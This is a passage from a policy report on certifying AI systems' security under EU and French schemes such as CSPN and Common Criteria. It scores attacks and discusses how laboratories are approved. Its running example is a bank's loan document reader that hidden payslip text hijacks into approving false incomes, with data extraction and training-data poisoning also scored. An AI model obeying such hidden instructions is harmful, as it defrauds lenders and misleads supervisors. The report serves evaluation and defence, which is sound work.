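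Starting with a supplement for products seems better, because laboratories would gain experience with real cases before anyone fixed the rules of a larger scheme. A scheme for hosted AI could come later and borrow from the cloud scheme, if that is ever finished. France could test the method earlier through ANSSI's existing national certification. EU law allows a national scheme only while no EU scheme covers the same subject matter, and the French certificate would carry no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. That is an advantage for a trial, because a mistake would not prevent any supervisor from acting.

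### Whether certification is premature

The argument for waiting is that defences have performed badly. A certification body relying on the original evaluations would have certified most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later defeated with adapted attacks. Newer products are stronger, but in Anthropic's coding tests a filter still did little to stop a persistent attacker.

Certificates could make matters worse. Buyers who see a mark may stop asking what the laboratory tested, and vendors may spend their money on passing the known test. Under Article 42(2), the supervisor would also have to presume a certified system was secure against an attack that criminals might have been sharing for a month. Critics conclude that evaluators should publish test reports for now and hold off on certificates until some defence has withstood attacks.

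The usual reply is that no security certificate guarantees complete protection. In 2024, the French company NinjaLab found a flaw in Infineon's security chips that had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Governments and banks continued to buy certified chips because evaluation had removed many easier attacks and the remaining one was hard to carry out. An AI certificate could make a similarly limited claim, such as that version 3.2 of a document reader, with named settings, resisted two specialists who knew its safeguards and worked on it for 12 days. That would be true, and a bank comparing products would find it more useful than the vendor's own figures.

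The comparison with chips is imperfect because a hidden text is easier to reuse than NinjaLab's attack, which required specialised equipment and physical possession of the device, so a thief would have to repeat it for every chip. Once one broker finds a hidden text, it can be copied effortlessly, and every bank with the same reader is exposed on the same day. The statement about 12 days of resistance is still true at that point, but it no longer helps anyone decide what to buy.

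Claims about a system's design, such as that it takes the income only from a trusted tax record, tend to last longer than other claims. A laboratory can verify them from the design and the running software, and no new hidden text can make them false. They are ready for certification now and could reasonably carry a presumption. A laboratory can also report a claim that the language model itself resists hidden instructions, with the date and the effort spent on testing, but that claim should not remain binding on a supervisor for several years.

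The dispute therefore depends largely on how long defences last. If the best available ones survived adaptive attacks for about as long as a certificate remained valid, most of the case for waiting would disappear. Anthropic's perfect result for browser-using models is a sign of progress, but it is weak evidence of how long those safeguards will last. ENISA or INESIA could collect better evidence by retesting the same defences every three months with new attacks and publishing how long each defence lasted.

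## Writing the evaluation method: security claims, attack ratings and pass thresholds

If one laboratory passes a document reader and another fails it, a certificate depends on the choice of laboratory as much as on the product. A scheme therefore needs a written method that sets out what the maker must claim, how evaluators attack the product and score their attacks, and which score passes. Laboratories already have such methods for conventional products. The most relevant to the bank are the international Common Criteria and France's lighter CSPN (*certification de sécurité de premier niveau*, or first-level security certification).

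### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The maker starts by writing a security target, which defines the scope of the evaluation and the requirements for one specific product (*Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, 2019). For the bank's loan system, the target would name the assets to protect (the recorded income, the loan decision and customers' data) and the attacker, a dishonest broker with a customer account. It would also list the functions that protect the assets, such as the tax-notice check and the limits on what the reader can write to the database. The certificate covers only what is in the target, so a buyer should read the target first.

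A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for a whole class of products. Users usually write it, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022). The profile for web browsers, for example, requires secure handling of cookies and a sandbox around the part of the browser that displays pages. Without a profile, each maker of a document reader could write its own security target, and vaguer targets would be easier to meet.

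The evaluators check the target, study the design and user guides, look at how the developer controls versions, and test the product's functions. Then, under the method in Common Criteria (2022), they look for known vulnerabilities in public sources, study the design for new ones, and attack the product. They must document each attack in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it. Finally, they decide whether an attacker of a given strength could succeed.

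The maker chooses that strength from five levels of vulnerability analysis. At levels 1 and 2, the product has to resist an attacker with "Basic" attack potential, at level 3 "Enhanced-Basic", at level 4 "Moderate" and at level 5 "High". The product can still pass with a flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit, and the evaluators report the flaw as a residual vulnerability. A note from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's scheme, limits this duty to flaws one category above the chosen attacker, so after a Basic evaluation the evaluators don't have to report a flaw that only a Moderate attacker could exploit.

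A Common Criteria evaluation would examine the bank's system more thoroughly than LNE's test did, because the evaluators would also study the design and the development process. At level 3 and above, the bank would have to provide detailed design documents and some of the source code, which it could do for the tax-notice check but not for the language model.

### What the CSPN would ask of the bank

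The CSPN limits the evaluators' time. The current procedure, ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023), sets a standard workload of 25 person-days within eight weeks. Evaluators get 10 more person-days if essential security functions rely on cryptography. ANSSI can adjust the workload, but only between 15 and 60 person-days.

CSPN evaluators have 25 days, as LNE did for the bank, but they have to do more in that time. ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) describes five phases. The evaluators analyse the security target, install the product, review its documentation, check that its security functions work as claimed, and then attack it. Meanwhile, the sponsor may not contact them unless they ask, and may not update the product, so a maker can't repair each flaw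 as soon as the evaluators find it.

Under the current rules, the bank's document reader would probably not be eligible. ANSSI refuses to certify technologies for which it has no established body of knowledge about attacks and defences. It accepts only certain security functions, including access control, encryption, data protection and logging. It excludes functions that analyse content or detect attacks, such as file filters, which evaluators consider only as possible entry points for attackers. The CSPN also excludes "know your customer" systems, which enrol new customers and are similar to a payslip reader. A language model hosted by the vendor would be a further problem, because ANSSI expects users to be able to switch off connections to outside services.

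The bank could not solve this by leaving the reader out of the security target, because ANSSI rejects misleading targets. Its example is a firewall whose only evaluated function is the administrator's login, and a loan system certified only for its login page would be similarly misleading.

But if a product contains an analysis engine that is too complex to evaluate, the procedure lets the maker write a target that assumes an attacker has already taken over the engine. The maker then adds a function that protects the sensitive assets from the engine, and the evaluators test that function. For the bank, the evaluators would assume that the language model does whatever the broker wants, and check whether a false income could still affect the loan decision. The bank's present system would fail, because LNE found a text that sometimes got past the tax-notice check, but a system that took the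 income from a trusted tax record could pass.

A sponsor may also pay a laboratory to develop a method for a new technology and submit it to ANSSI for approval. ANSSI expects this to take about as much work as a CSPN evaluation. A group of banks could share the cost of a method for document readers and start before the AI Act's duties apply.

### Scoring an attack

Evaluators compare attacks using a score called attack potential. In the Common Criteria evaluation method (ISO/IEC 18045), this score is the sum of points for five factors.

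| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: the attack is not feasible |
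| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several kinds of bespoke: 9 |

These values come from the November 2022 edition. The fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *Sécurité de l'information, cybersécurité et protection de la vie privée* (2026), was published in May 2026. Its list of main changes includes terminology and the evaluators' tasks, but not the scores. A new scheme should still take its values from the 2026 table.

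"Restricted" knowledge is information the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and "critical" knowledge is information only a few people have. The window of opportunity measures how much access the attacker needs. The window is easy if the attack takes less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product, and moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples.

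A low score means an easy attack. In the CSPN, ANSSI considers attacks with 0 to 9 points to be within reach of a Basic attacker, and those with 10 to 13 within reach of an Enhanced-Basic one. The product fails if an attack in either range succeeds, but attacks with 14 points or more do not count against it. The CSPN uses the same points as the table above except for equipment, where it gives 2 points for specialised software and uses other tables for attacks that need special hardware.

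Suppose the evaluators find two attacks on a document reader. In the first, a hidden instruction changes the recorded income. In the second, an outsider extracts details of earlier customers from the model.

| Factor | Prompt injection | Data extraction | Data extraction with an AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One day: 0 | Three weeks: 4 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
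| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 7 |

The prompt injection scores 3, so the product fails. If data extraction were the only successful attack, the product would barely pass, with a score of 14. But if an AI tool let a proficient attacker do the same work in a day, the score would drop to 7, and the unchanged product would no longer resist even a Basic attacker.

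A result this close to the threshold also depends on the evaluators' judgement. If they found the restricted information on the vendor's public website, the original extraction would score 11 and the product would fail. Common Criteria acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

### How much AI shortens expert work

An attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is evidence that AI can reduce the time an attack takes. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers cannot break, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found it in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's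 designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Two years of work would score 19 points for elapsed time, and 60 hours scores 1. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the reviewers were presumably not working on HAWK full time and nobody knows how long they would have needed to find the flaw. The case is weaker evidence that AI replaces expertise, because a researcher worked with the model. Common Criteria evaluators would not have scored the attack, because their method excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from the vulnerability analysis.

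The table has no factor for money, although $100,000 would deter most loan brokers. Evaluators could treat expensive computing as specialised equipment, which would add 4 points under Common Criteria. The AI-assisted data extraction would then score 11 instead of 7, which is still too low for the CSPN.

Common Criteria already allows for tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs, and notes that others may create such tools and distribute them freely. It also says that when an attacker can substitute time, expertise or equipment for one another, evaluators should count the combination that takes the least effort. The table can therefore stay the same, but laboratories have to try attacks with the AI models an attacker could buy before they rate the effort. A model that only a few organisations can use might count as specialised or bespoke equipment until a comparable one goes on general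 sale.

The evaluators should also publish the points for each factor. In the original data extraction, 10 of the 14 points came from time and expertise, which AI tools seem to reduce fastest. Another attack might also score 14 because it needs critical knowledge (11 points) and a proficient attacker (3 points). If AI let a layman carry it out, it would still score 11, which is beyond a Basic attacker. Scores that depend mostly on secret knowledge should last longer, though an attacker might use AI to trick an employee into revealing it.

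The Swedish reporting rule is risky for AI products. A buyer might never hear about a flaw that needs a Moderate attacker today, and AI tools could enable a Basic attacker to exploit it before the certificate expires. A scheme for AI systems should require evaluators to report every attack they know of, whatever its score.

### The effort to discover an attack and the effort to repeat it

The general table combines the effort of finding an attack with the effort of using it. This works poorly for the hidden text used to obtain seven loans in LNE's test. LNE's testers worked on new texts for 12 working days, or just over two weeks (4 points). They were experts (6) and knew details of the safeguards that the bank does not publish (3). Access to the system was easy (1). The total is 14, so this attack would not count against the bank under the CSPN threshold.

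Once the text is public, a layman can use it, so the score falls to 1, the single point for easy access. The bank's system would therefore pass only until the text leaked.

Evaluators of smart cards have long used a different table. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation by an industry body for secure devices, shows that this table scores identification (finding an attack) and exploitation (using it) separately. Time spent on identification can add up to 6 points, and time spent on exploitation up to 10. The presentation also describes the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic" and remote attacks on connected devices as far more interesting than physical ones.

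For the bank, a laboratory could report 14 points for discovery and 1 for reuse. If the scheme required both scores to reach 14, every document reader for which the laboratory found a working hidden text would fail, because text is always easy to copy. That seems right when software approves loans automatically, since the maker should block the text before anyone issues a certificate. If a clerk checks every income figure, the scheme could accept a lower reuse score and state the clerk's check as a condition.

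### A simpler French score

Hub France IA and Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre, use a simpler calculation in their white paper on attacks. They rate five criteria from 1 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy) and take the average:

ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) ÷ 5

An attack with an average of 2.5 or more counts as easy. The prompt injection from the earlier example would score 2 for expertise and 3 for everything else, for an average of 2.8. The data extraction would take several weeks (1), no special resources (3), advanced skills (1), some knowledge of the system (2) and public access (3), for an average of 2.0, or medium. With the AI tool, the time score would rise to 3 and the expertise score to 2, for an average of 2.6, or easy. The two methods therefore rank the three cases in the same order.

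But an average can hide a serious obstacle. An attack that requires administrator rights but is otherwise trivial would score (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.6, which is also "easy". Under Common Criteria, difficult access alone adds 10 points, and evaluators can rule out the attack if the attacker has no realistic access.

The white paper's impact score is also an average. The payslip attack would have a high impact on integrity and reliability (3 each). If the evaluator rates availability and confidentiality as low (1 each), the average is 2, or medium. If the evaluator marks them as not applicable, the average excludes them and rises to 3, or high. Whether a system passes should not depend on that choice.

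The white paper describes its ratings as qualitative and says readers should adapt them to their own organisation. It also says the time ratings are especially likely to become outdated, because an attack that took a day three years ago may take less now. The bank could use the score to decide which threats to examine first, but a certification body needs finer distinctions.

### Functions without a complete specification

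Evaluators normally compare a product with its specification. If the bank specifies that its website rejects files larger than 10 megabytes, evaluators can check the code and upload a larger file. The bank can also specify that the reader ignores hidden instructions, but nobody can identify the part of the model that does this, so evaluators can only observe how the model behaves on the documents they try.

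The most reliable adaptation is to assume, as ANSSI does, that the attacker already controls the component. The evaluators then need a specification of the safeguards around the model, but not of the model itself. This works when the system has another trustworthy source for the applicant's income. If the payslip is the only evidence, for example because the applicant has just changed jobs, no safeguard outside the model can recover the true figure.

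For such cases, the maker could write a behavioural specification listing the accepted document types, the languages, and the results that hidden text must not change. The laboratory would then test for compliance using documents the maker had never seen. This gives the evaluators a clear definition of failure, but their verdict covers only a sample of possible documents. The certificate should therefore list claims tested this way separately from claims about the design.

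A protection profile for document readers could combine both kinds of claim. It could require makers to isolate the component that handles untrusted content, as the browser profile does with its sandbox. It could also require a log of every document, narrow database permissions and a second source for important figures. No such profile seems to be in general use. Its absence matters for trade as well as security. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* reported in 2019 that the United States accepted an evaluation carried out there only if the product conformed strictly to an approved profile.

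A working group of the international standards bodies is still laying the basis for such a profile. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), the group began studying the evaluation of AI in April 2024. The study covers threats and security objectives specific to AI, and has led to a project, ISO/IEC 26160, to extend the Common Criteria standards to AI functions. The group is also examining whether the idea of a target of evaluation needs to change, because it assumes a product installed on the customer's premises and may not fit cases such as AI and cloud services. In March 2026, the group extended this study by six months.

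### Attacks that succeed only some of the time

The attack potential score treats an attack as something that either works or does not. LNE's best text obtained a loan in 7% of attempts. Common Criteria has a partial answer, because it allows evaluators to calculate from an initial test whether repeated attempts would probably succeed. If attempts are independent, the number an attacker needs depends on the success rate as follows:

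| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10 | 42 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

One possible adaptation is an extra factor that adds points for the number of queries an attack needs. But these points would make it easier for a product to pass. Suppose the AI-assisted data extraction needed 10,000 queries and the scheme added 7 points for them. The score would rise from 7 to 14 and the product would pass, although a script could send the queries overnight.

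Queries are an obstacle only if the operator limits or notices them. The existing window of opportunity factor could cover this. If evaluators treated each loan application as one sample of the product, 42 applications would count as moderate access (4 points) and 299 as difficult (10). The maker would have to prove that the system stops or flags a broker who submits that many. Attempts on a private copy of the model should add points only for the time they take.

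The scheme could also set a maximum success rate alongside the score. Since an attacker can try again, it could limit the chance of at least one success across all the applications the system accepts from one person. If the maximum chance is 5% and a broker can submit ten applications, the success rate per attempt has to stay below about 0.5%, or about 0.05% for 100 applications. LNE's text would fail in both cases.

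This rule also affects the cost of the evaluation. By the usual confidence bounds, the laboratory needs about 600 independent attack attempts, all unsuccessful, to show a success rate below 0.5%, and about 6,000 to show one below 0.05%. A bank that effectively limits applications therefore makes its system safer and cheaper to certify. A broker who recruits many customers could get round this limit, so the evaluators would have to attack it too.

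Research supports keeping the figures separate. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine learning that its developers tried out on autonomous vehicles, concludes that no single value can represent the attacker's effort, and uses four values that people have to interpret individually. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar problem with face morphing, in which an attacker blends photographs of two people so that both can pass as the person in the picture. It argues that expertise, knowledge and equipment cannot capture the risk, and proposes a separate measure.

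### Repairs that change the whole model

When evaluators find a flaw in ordinary software, the developer can often fix it by changing a few lines of code, and the evaluators can concentrate on the parts the change affects. If the bank's vendor retrains the language model to resist a hidden text, however, the change may affect how the model reads every document. The new version could resist that text but be manipulated by another that had failed against the old version.

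The laboratory therefore has to repeat all its attacks and its checks on clean documents after retraining, and add some new attacks. Under the CSPN, this would require a new evaluation, because the maker cannot change the product during the first one. ANSSI can reduce the workload to as little as 15 person-days if the same product has been evaluated before, but this would often be a mistake for a retrained model.

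Repairing the system around the model is usually better. CSPN evaluators may propose settings or conditions of use that make a flaw harder to exploit, and give a second opinion on the product in that configuration. For the bank, they could propose that a clerk approve every loan above a certain amount, then repeat LNE's test and measure how many loans still got through. The clerk's check takes some staff time but leaves the model unchanged, so the earlier results remain useful. The certificate would have to state this condition clearly, because a bank that later dropped the check would be running a different system from the one certified.

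### Training data outside the product

Common Criteria evaluators can examine how the developer protects its offices, controls versions and delivers the product. Both methods may also require the developer to list components from other suppliers, and ANSSI refuses products with components whose vulnerabilities nobody tracks. But a model's training data are not usually a component of the finished product, so a poisoned collection of loan files could fall outside all these checks.

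A scheme could require a separate document on the data supply, listing the sources, the dates of collection and everyone who could change the data. Checksums (short codes that change when someone alters a file) would show whether the data stayed the same between collection and training. The bank could provide this evidence for its own archive, but probably not for the data behind the public language model it started from. Checksums also do not show whether the data were clean when the bank collected them.

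Adding a score for access to the training data would be less useful, because the table already includes points for the attacker's knowledge and access. Suppose an employee could poison the archive in a day (0 points) with proficient skills (3), sensitive knowledge (7) and easy access (1). The attack scores 11, and the product fails. Another 4 points for access to the training data would raise the score to 15, and the product would pass even though the attack would be no harder.

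The security target is a better place to describe this access. It could state that the attacker is an employee who can add loan files but not change existing ones, and the evaluators would score the remaining effort with the normal factors. If a vendor does not disclose its model's training data, the certificate should state that the evaluation did not cover poisoning by the vendor's suppliers.

### Work on new criteria

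A new international standard, ISO/IEC 25959, may soon provide a table for rating attack potential against image recognition based on deep learning, for example in face recognition and autonomous driving. Work began in September 2025, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, and the text was still a working draft in March 2026. The draft allows other fields to use the table. It could help to rate attacks that alter a scanned payslip so that the software reading it mistakes one digit for another, but attacks that use hidden instructions exploit the language model and would probably need different ratings.

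ANSSI could adopt such a table without rewriting the CSPN, because its criteria allow special tables for certain categories of products. Smart cards and hardware with secure enclosures already have them.

The agency has a more immediate reason to develop a method. ANSSI's *L'IA au service de la détection*, which presents a market study of 18 makers of security products, names certifying such products when they contain AI as one of the agency's main lines of work. The makers mostly use predictive AI for detection, for instance to find malicious files or unusual network traffic, and the current CSPN cannot evaluate these functions. Ten of the 18 also host predictive models at least partly in the cloud, so evaluators would have to decide where the product ends.

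La Lettre reports that ANSSI sought a second opinion on AI evaluations in August 2026 for its SEPIA working group. The group therefore seems to have had an approach for others to review, but a maker seeking a certificate for an AI product cannot count on France having a finished method.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, took a different approach in its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue* (AIC4, 2021), which covers AI services that run in the cloud and builds on the agency's general cloud criteria, C5. An auditor checks how the provider deals with security and robustness, data quality, reliability and other subjects. The catalogue suits a hosted language model better than Common Criteria does, and it covers the handling of training data. But it does not rate attacks by attack potential, so a bank could not learn from an AIC4 report how much effort a broker would need to carry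 out an attack.

A reviewer could test SEPIA's approach on a document reader with known weaknesses. Two laboratories would evaluate the same version separately and compare their scores for each factor. If one gave the data extraction 14 points and the other 11, the product would pass in one laboratory and fail in the other, and ANSSI could see from the factor scores which definition to tighten. The laboratories could repeat the ratings six months later with the newest AI tools. If most scores had dropped by several points, ANSSI would need a higher pass threshold or a shorter validity period for certificates.

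## Approving laboratories and keeping certificates valid after changes

Even with a good written method, the reliability of a certificate depends on the evaluators' skill. A laboratory that has never attacked a language model could follow every step, find no vulnerabilities and pass the bank's document reader. A certification scheme therefore needs a way to decide which laboratories to approve, and rules for what happens to a certificate when the bank changes its system, possibly only a week after the evaluation.

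### How France approves laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories. To be accredited under it, a laboratory must show that it is impartial, that its staff are competent, that its methods are valid, and that an outsider could trace each result through its records. In France, the national accreditation body, Cofrac, checks this. Accreditation covers only named kinds of tests, so a laboratory accredited to evaluate firewalls has not shown that it can attack a document reader.

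For Common Criteria, ANSSI requires both this accreditation and its own approval, which *Licensing of Evaluation Facilities* (2025) describes. After a first audit, the candidate laboratory evaluates a real product under close supervision. The laboratory must find a client willing to take part, even though ANSSI will not certify the product until it has approved the laboratory. If a second audit goes well, the laboratory receives a two-year licence, which also authorises it to work at the EUCC's higher assurance level.

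The rules for approving laboratories are easier to meet for the CSPN, the lighter French certificate. The ten criteria in ANSSI's *Agrément des centres d'évaluation en vue de la Certification de sécurité* (2025) do not include ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, although candidates still go through an audit and a pilot evaluation. A small company that specialises in attacking AI systems could probably start with CSPN approval.

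No laboratory can yet apply for an AI category, because ANSSI's 13 CSPN product types do not include one. ANSSI's *Les centres d'évaluation pour la certification de sécurité de premier niveau (CSPN)* lists 11 laboratories, eight of them approved for software. LNE is not on the list, so although it could test the bank's system for the supervisor, it could not carry out a CSPN evaluation of it.

ANSSI has two precedents for approving laboratories to evaluate AI. In March 2025 it created a category for post-quantum cryptography, which a laboratory can hold only if it also holds the category for standard cryptography. An AI category could likewise require approval for ordinary software. ANSSI also lets two laboratories with different skills share the evaluation of secure hardware, provided they write one report that states which laboratory did each task. LNE could attack the document reader while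 a software laboratory examined the login page, the database and the access rights. This would suit the bank's system well, as long as one of them was explicitly assigned to test the connection between the reader and the loan software.

ANSSI can also lower or remove its approval. When a laboratory no longer meets a criterion, it has one month to agree on a plan for correcting the problem. In serious cases ANSSI monitors the laboratory more closely, but it keeps the monitoring confidential and makes only suspensions public. This confidentiality protects a laboratory from losing clients over a fault it can correct. But one resignation from a small AI team could remove most of the relevant skill, and buyers would not know that ANSSI had doubts about the laboratory that did the evaluation for a new certificate.

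### Notified bodies under the AI Act

A laboratory tests a product, while a notified body decides whether a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements. The bank can assess its own system, but a maker of face-recognition systems may need a notified body to do the assessment.

Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body must not have helped design or sell the system, and it must not offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. It may use outside experts, but it must have enough in-house expertise to judge their work. A national authority designates the body, and the Commission and other member states can object.

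Cybersecurity is only one part of what a notified body assesses, along with areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Many candidates for this role will come from product safety and may have no one who can attack a language model. They could subcontract this work to an approved security laboratory, but Article 33 requires the provider's agreement. A provider could therefore refuse the laboratory it thinks is most likely to find weaknesses. The notified body should record such a refusal and ask for an equally capable replacement.

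Member states have also been slow to set up their conformity assessment frameworks, according to a recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Notified bodies that start late will have little time to recruit and will compete with security laboratories for the same few specialists.

### Testing the laboratories

An AI evaluation requires most of the skills of a software evaluation and several others. The team has to be able to design attacks for a particular model and its safeguards, and know enough statistics to work out how certain the results are. It also has to be able to trace training data, look for signs of poisoning and check the program that grades the results. For the bank's system, the team should include or consult someone who knows how lenders verify income.

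ANSSI can ask CSPN laboratories to place each evaluator at one of three levels for each skill. An evaluator with "knowledge" works under supervision, one with "mastery" works alone, and one with "expertise" has several years of experience and can review other people's work. Years of experience are a poor measure of skill in attacking AI, because a researcher who spent five years fooling image classifiers may never have hijacked an AI system that reads documents. ANSSI would learn more by asking for examples of successful attacks on current systems from the past year.

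It would learn even more by giving every laboratory the same system with planted weaknesses. ISO/IEC 17025 already expects laboratories to compare their results with those of others where they can, and ANSSI may ask a laboratory to demonstrate its skills by a set date. Suppose the organisers build an imitation loan system with ten weaknesses. For example, the document reader follows hidden instructions in page footers, the tax-notice check fails on photographs, and poisoned loan files make the scoring model favour applicants from one employer. Each laboratory gets 25 person-days and the usual documents, but is not told how many weaknesses there are. The laboratories also spend some of their time testing a repaired copy, which shows whether any of them report flaws that do not exist.

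If the pass mark is eight out of ten, and if the weaknesses are independent and equally hard to find, the chance of passing depends on the laboratory's skill as follows:

| Share of such weaknesses the laboratory usually finds | Chance of finding at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 93% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 50% | 5% |

One exercise can therefore expose a poor laboratory, but it does not reliably rank good ones. A laboratory that finds eight weaknesses may have outperformed one that finds seven only by chance. ANSSI should combine the results of several exercises before it restricts a licence, and look closely at any weakness that most laboratories missed.

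The organisers also have to keep the weaknesses secret and build a new system each time, because evaluators change jobs and talk to one another. Nobody who built the system may work for a laboratory that takes the test, so if LNE wanted approval, Inria would have to build the system instead. Even a perfect score would not show that a laboratory could find the subtler, natural weaknesses of a carefully protected product.

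### When the maker pays for the evaluation

The maker or another sponsor chooses and pays the laboratory. A laboratory that fails many products may lose clients to a more lenient one, so it is under pressure to pass products even when makers do not ask for a favourable result.

In the French scheme, the state funds the certification centre, which charges nothing and does not advise makers, according to ANSSI's *Manuel qualité* (2025). ANSSI makes the final decision, so a laboratory cannot sell a certificate. In a CSPN evaluation, the maker does not see the laboratory's report until ANSSI has approved it. Evaluators may not work on a product if they advised on its design or security target. Common Criteria laboratories must also regularly report their consulting and other outside work to ANSSI.

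The parent company can still earn consulting fees from the same client through a separate team. ANSSI also keeps the existence of an evaluation confidential by default, and the maker decides whether to publish the certification report, so buyers hear mostly about successes. A maker whose document reader failed in one laboratory could try another, and the public would know only about the second attempt.

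Bias would also be unusually hard to detect in an AI evaluation, because two honest laboratories can get quite different success rates. ANSSI scores risks to the impartiality of its own work by multiplying severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each on a scale from 1 to 4. A biased decision that was very serious (4), happened at most once a year (1) and was impossible to detect (4) would score 16. That score falls between "medium", which ends at 12, and "high", which begins at 24. An AI scheme should treat a score of 16 as high and take preventive action.

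The scheme could assign the laboratory, perhaps by lot, and pay it from a common fund. This would remove most of the incentive to please the client, but it works less well if only two or three laboratories can evaluate AI, and the laboratory drawn may not have time for the work. Alternatively, a second laboratory could repeat a random sample of evaluations. If the scheme issued 200 certificates a year, repeating 5% of them would mean ten evaluations of 25 person-days each, or 250 person-days, which is little more than one evaluator's working year. Repeating evaluations seems the better first step, provided that a laboratory can lose its approval if its results repeatedly look too favourable. The scheme should also require makers to disclose failed evaluations, including those abroad.

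### How many systems laboratories can evaluate

In Inc. Arabia, the head of a company that helped to build the UAE's national laboratory expects the laboratory to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of AI agents a year. At the CSPN's standard workload of 25 person-days each, 10,000 evaluations would take 250,000 person-days, or about 1,100 person-years if an evaluator works 225 days a year.

| Work in one year | Staff time per system | Person-years |
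|---|---|---|
| 10,000 standard CSPN evaluations | 25 days | 1,111 |
| 10,000 evaluations at the CSPN minimum | 15 days | 667 |
| 10,000 automated tests with a brief human check | 2 hours | 13 |
| 200 standard CSPN evaluations | 25 days | 22 |

France's eight software laboratories could complete 1,440 evaluations a year if each had 20 evaluators who did nothing else. That is far below the first figure, and ANSSI would also have to review every report.

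Automated attackers will reduce the work, but people still have to understand what the product is for, check that the security target isn't misleading and judge how much harm an attack could do. Even if this took only five person-days per system, 10,000 evaluations would take about 220 person-years.

The only realistic arrangement is to test most systems automatically and evaluate a few in depth. The scheme could choose those few by possible harm, giving priority to systems that grant loans without human review, and add some at random so that no maker can be sure of avoiding a deep evaluation. At two hours for each of 10,000 automated tests and 25 days for each of 200 deep evaluations, the work would take about 35 person-years. A country could recruit that many people within a few years.

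Certificates based on automated tests have to make different claims from those based on deep evaluations. After an automated test, the scheme could certify only that a document reader resisted a named collection of attacks on a given date, and state that nobody studied its design. After a deep evaluation, the certificate could state how long specialists had attacked the product without success and include claims about its design.

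If both products carried the same logo, buyers would choose the cheaper certificate. The EU Cybersecurity Act already distinguishes certificates by how thorough the evaluation is. At the "substantial" level, evaluators check at least for publicly known vulnerabilities and test the security functions. At the "high" level, they also carry out penetration tests to see whether the product resists skilled attackers. The scheme should never grant the high level on the basis of automated attacks alone. It should also limit what a certificate based only on such attacks covers. Otherwise, a bank could use a two-hour check to obtain a broad presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

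### Recognition in other countries

Every EU member state must recognise an EUCC certificate issued in any other, so a vendor in Munich can have a product evaluated once and sell it with the same certificate in Paris and Madrid. Before the EUCC, a group of European countries recognised one another's certificates under the SOG-IS agreement. Recognition went up to evaluation assurance level 7, the highest, for smart cards and some secure hardware, but only to level 4 for other products, including ordinary software.

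The worldwide Common Criteria arrangement, the CCRA, has more than 30 members but covers less. Members generally recognise evaluations up to level 2, or evaluations against a jointly developed protection profile. Japan and the United States would therefore recognise a French level 4 evaluation of a document reader only up to level 2. A joint profile for document readers could change this.

The manual of the French agency ANSSI lists a mutual recognition agreement with its German counterpart, BSI, for light certificates, which come from evaluations with a fixed time limit, such as the French CSPN and the German BSZ. In 2024, ANSSI aligned its CSPN criteria with EN 17640, the European standard for such evaluations, which should make it easier for other countries to join the agreement. The agreement does not yet help the bank's document reader, because the CSPN's present rules would exclude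 the reader.

Recognition saves makers money, but it also means that one country's mistake in approving a laboratory affects the others. If a country approved a laboratory that could not attack language models, the laboratory's certificates would still be valid throughout the EU, and the French supervisor would have to presume that the certified systems were secure. The certification authorities already audit one another under these agreements. For AI, they should also send their laboratories the same system with planted weaknesses and compare the results before recognising any certificates. Without an agreed method, two countries could mean quite different things by "resistant".

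### A year of changes at the bank

Suppose the bank has repaired its loan system and obtained a certificate under a French trial scheme. The certificate contains two claims. The design claim is that no text in an uploaded document can change the recorded income if the applicant has a trusted tax record. Some applicants have changed jobs and have no suitable record, so the language model still reads their payslips. For them, the behaviour claim is that a hidden instruction leads to automatic approval in fewer than 0.5% of attempts.

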